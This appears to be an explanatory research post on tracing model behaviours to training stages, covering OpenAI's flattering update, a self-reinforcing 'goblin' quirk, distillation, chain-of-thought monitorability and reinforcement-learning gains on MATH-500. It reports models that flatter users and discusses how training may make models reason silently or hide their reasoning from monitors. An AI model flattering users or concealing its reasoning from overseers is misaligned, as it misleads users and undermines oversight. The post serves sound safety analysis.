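Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so each new reward passes when tested alone, but the two together produce a model that flatters users. Removing either reward from the final version would fix the problem, so a developer who tried only one removal would conclude that whichever reward they removed was the cause.

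However, OpenAI's published evidence doesn't establish that this is what happened. The separate changes looked good on the tests OpenAI ran, but its release process had no test specifically for flattery. The thumbs-up reward alone might have been enough to cause the flattery without anybody noticing. If OpenAI kept the versions with one change each, it could find out by testing them for flattery, without retraining.

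Even then, some combinations would be missing. Three changes can produce eight versions of a model. Testing each change alone and then all three together covers five: the old model, the three with a single change, and the one with all three. The three versions with two changes would remain untested, and the real update contained more than three changes.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the company judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable, and the model will then score better in trials that use those ratings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

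### What one stage passes to the next

Changing one component at a time avoids bundling, but it doesn't completely isolate a training stage, because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. Developers of reasoning models commonly fine-tune a base model on long written solutions and then apply reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes. If they leave out the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning starts from a different model, which produces different answers to be graded.

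Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes, so a reward that favoured goblins would have had nothing to reinforce if ChatGPT had never mentioned one. OpenAI's account explains how the habit could have grown, but not where the first mentions of goblins came from.

A training component can also affect a model's behaviour by shaping the data used in a later stage. Suppose developers reward playful answers in one stage, then fine-tune on answers saved from an earlier model, which may or may not have been trained with that reward. The invented figures show how many of the final model's answers contain a quirk.

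| | Saved answers from a model with the reward | Saved answers from a model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used | 12% | 5% |
| Reward not used | 4% | 1% |

The total effect of the reward is 12 − 1 = 11 percentage points. To measure it, the developers have to remove the reward from the whole training history, including the training of the model that wrote the saved answers. If they remove it now but keep the saved answers, they measure only the direct effect, which is 12 − 4 = 8 points. The other 3 points come from the reward's influence on the saved answers, an indirect effect that statisticians call mediation.

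With clean saved answers, the direct effect is only 5 − 1 = 4 points, and mediation accounts for 7. The split changes because the reward and the text reinforce each other, so the reward's direct effect has no single value. Developers deciding what to delete today need the first row and column as they stand, which show that dropping the reward leaves the quirk in 4% of answers and replacing the text leaves it in 5%.

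When each model's answers go into the training data of the next, the effect can build up over generations. OpenAI describes a loop of this kind for the goblins, in which a reward favours a playful style, the tic appears in more of the model's answers, and fine-tuning on those answers makes the model produce it more readily. In the simplest version,

next model's rate = carry-over × current rate + push from the reward

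With a carry-over of 0.8 and a push of 1 percentage point, the rate settles at 5%, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. If the developers then drop the reward, the next model still has the quirk in 4% of its answers, and the one after that in 3.2%. Comparing the next model with and without the reward would show a difference of 1 point, although the quirk would never have existed without the reward. With a carry-over of 1.2, the rate would keep growing after the reward was dropped. Real training won't follow a rule this simple, but the example shows that a reward may have started a behaviour even if the behaviour continues after the reward is removed.

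Keeping AI-written text out of the training data can weaken such loops. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without synthetic text from language models and tried to remove AI-written text from the sources it collected. This covers only pretraining, and later stages may still use model-written text.

Other developers pass text between models on purpose. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* explains that Qwen 3's developers trained its smaller models first on outputs from larger ones and then to match the larger models' logits. A habit in a small model could therefore come from a reward used only in training the large one. Removing each component of the small model's own training would not uncover that reward unless the researchers also changed the large model that taught it. Filtering signs of the habit out of the teacher's text might not be enough either, since students in the subliminal learning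 experiments picked up their teachers' favourite animals from lists of numbers.

### Blaming a whole stage

Laboratories also ask broader questions about what a stage of training does, such as how it affects the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text for signs of misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. But it works less well if the model can reason without writing anything down, or can control what its written reasoning reveals.

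In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects these two abilities in OpenAI's models. They attribute better silent reasoning to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. They report that reinforcement learning and model-written data can make models better at controlling their written reasoning. They treat both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

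They measure pretraining by perplexity, which is calculated from the model's average loss on text it has not seen. An average loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at silent reasoning, and concludes that improving perplexity consistently improves silent reasoning. To the extent that this conclusion rests on comparing finished models, it is an inference by concomitant variation, so something else that changed along with perplexity could explain the improvement.

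Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity, which is the average loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Architecture may also have changed in the later period. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its state through the same layers several times, and argues that such designs can improve silent reasoning further.

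A deeper difficulty is that nobody can set perplexity directly. Developers lower it by making the network larger, changing the architecture, improving the data or training for longer. Adding layers gives a network more steps of computation before it produces each token, so it might help silent reasoning more than adding data would, even if both lowered perplexity by the same amount. Perplexity is like the "power" that Avicenna assigned to scammony in that it stands for an underlying cause, here whatever made the model better at prediction.

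The years when perplexity barely changed could be more informative than its recent fall. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to post-training and reasoning. If silent reasoning improved between those two models, something besides perplexity must have contributed. If it stayed the same despite the new post-training, the case for pretraining as its source would be stronger.

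That test depends on the flat stretch being real. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for this. These figures also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, although the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this.

The record of open models suggests that differences in post-training may matter here, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that methods other than pretraining mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast reasoning models with downloadable parameters improved while the perplexity of their base models stayed the same. Their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose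 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. This estimate concerns general ability, not silent reasoning, but it means that a newer model usually differs from an older one in important ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models' control over their written reasoning quickly decreased with more post-training, whereas Wang, Low and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both may be right, because "post-training" covers many rewards and datasets, and some may strengthen an ability that others weaken. Whewell's complaint applies here, since engineers define training stages for their own convenience, and a stage may be too broad to have one effect.

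Developers sometimes need to find out whether a component of training had any effect at all. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, which might have taught them to hide things, and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence good enough to remove about 80% of the concern added by the accidental grading. Some doubt is reasonable, since finding no effect is informative only if the comparison could have detected one.

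### Comparing open models

Outsiders can change one thing about an open model and leave the rest alone, which they can't do with ChatGPT. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes tests of Ouro, a family of looped models. The researchers varied the number of loops within each of two Ouro models, rather than comparing a looped model with an ordinary one from another maker, and measured how well a monitor could follow the reasoning on eight tasks.

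They also checked whether more loops affected monitorability by changing how often a model succeeds or how much it writes. Across 32 comparisons of four loops with eight, neither change was significantly correlated with the change in monitorability. The correlations for reasoning length were 0.248 and 0.172. Length could still have a modest influence, because with 32 comparisons a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. But the design rules out differences in pretraining data, which no comparison of OpenAI's successive releases can do.

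When a model family has saved checkpoints, researchers can test the same model before and after a training stage. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the base version of Olmo-3-7B gets 42% right and its reinforcement-learning version gets 75%. This seems to show that reinforcement learning taught the model a good deal of mathematics.

Sophie Wang, Amil Dravid and colleagues tested another possibility in a paper of October 2026, which Yang Jingli (2026) described for the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi. They noticed that about half of the base model's correct answers began with a full stop and two line breaks, compared with 14% of its wrong answers. Punctuation contains no mathematics, and the pattern might only have meant that the model began its answers to easy problems in that way. So the researchers intervened:

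1. They searched for short openings that the base model was fairly likely to write.
2. They had it continue from each opening several times, and compared how consistent the results were.
3. They chose one opening and placed it at the start of the model's answers.

The opening chosen for Olmo was a full stop followed by "Okay". When its answers were made to start with those two tokens, the base model got 78% right with no change to its parameters, slightly more than the version with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore not necessary for that level of performance. The model already had most of the ability after the earlier stages, and reinforcement learning may have worked partly by making it start its answers in a way that brought the ability out.

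The comparison of checkpoints correctly showed the score rising from 42% to 75%, but those two scores alone can't show whether the gain came from learning mathematics or from learning how to begin. Holding the opening fixed in both versions helps separate these explanations. If the reinforcement-learning version stays near 75%, the opening probably accounts for most of what it gained on this test. If it scores well above 78%, reinforcement learning has added something that a good opening can't provide.
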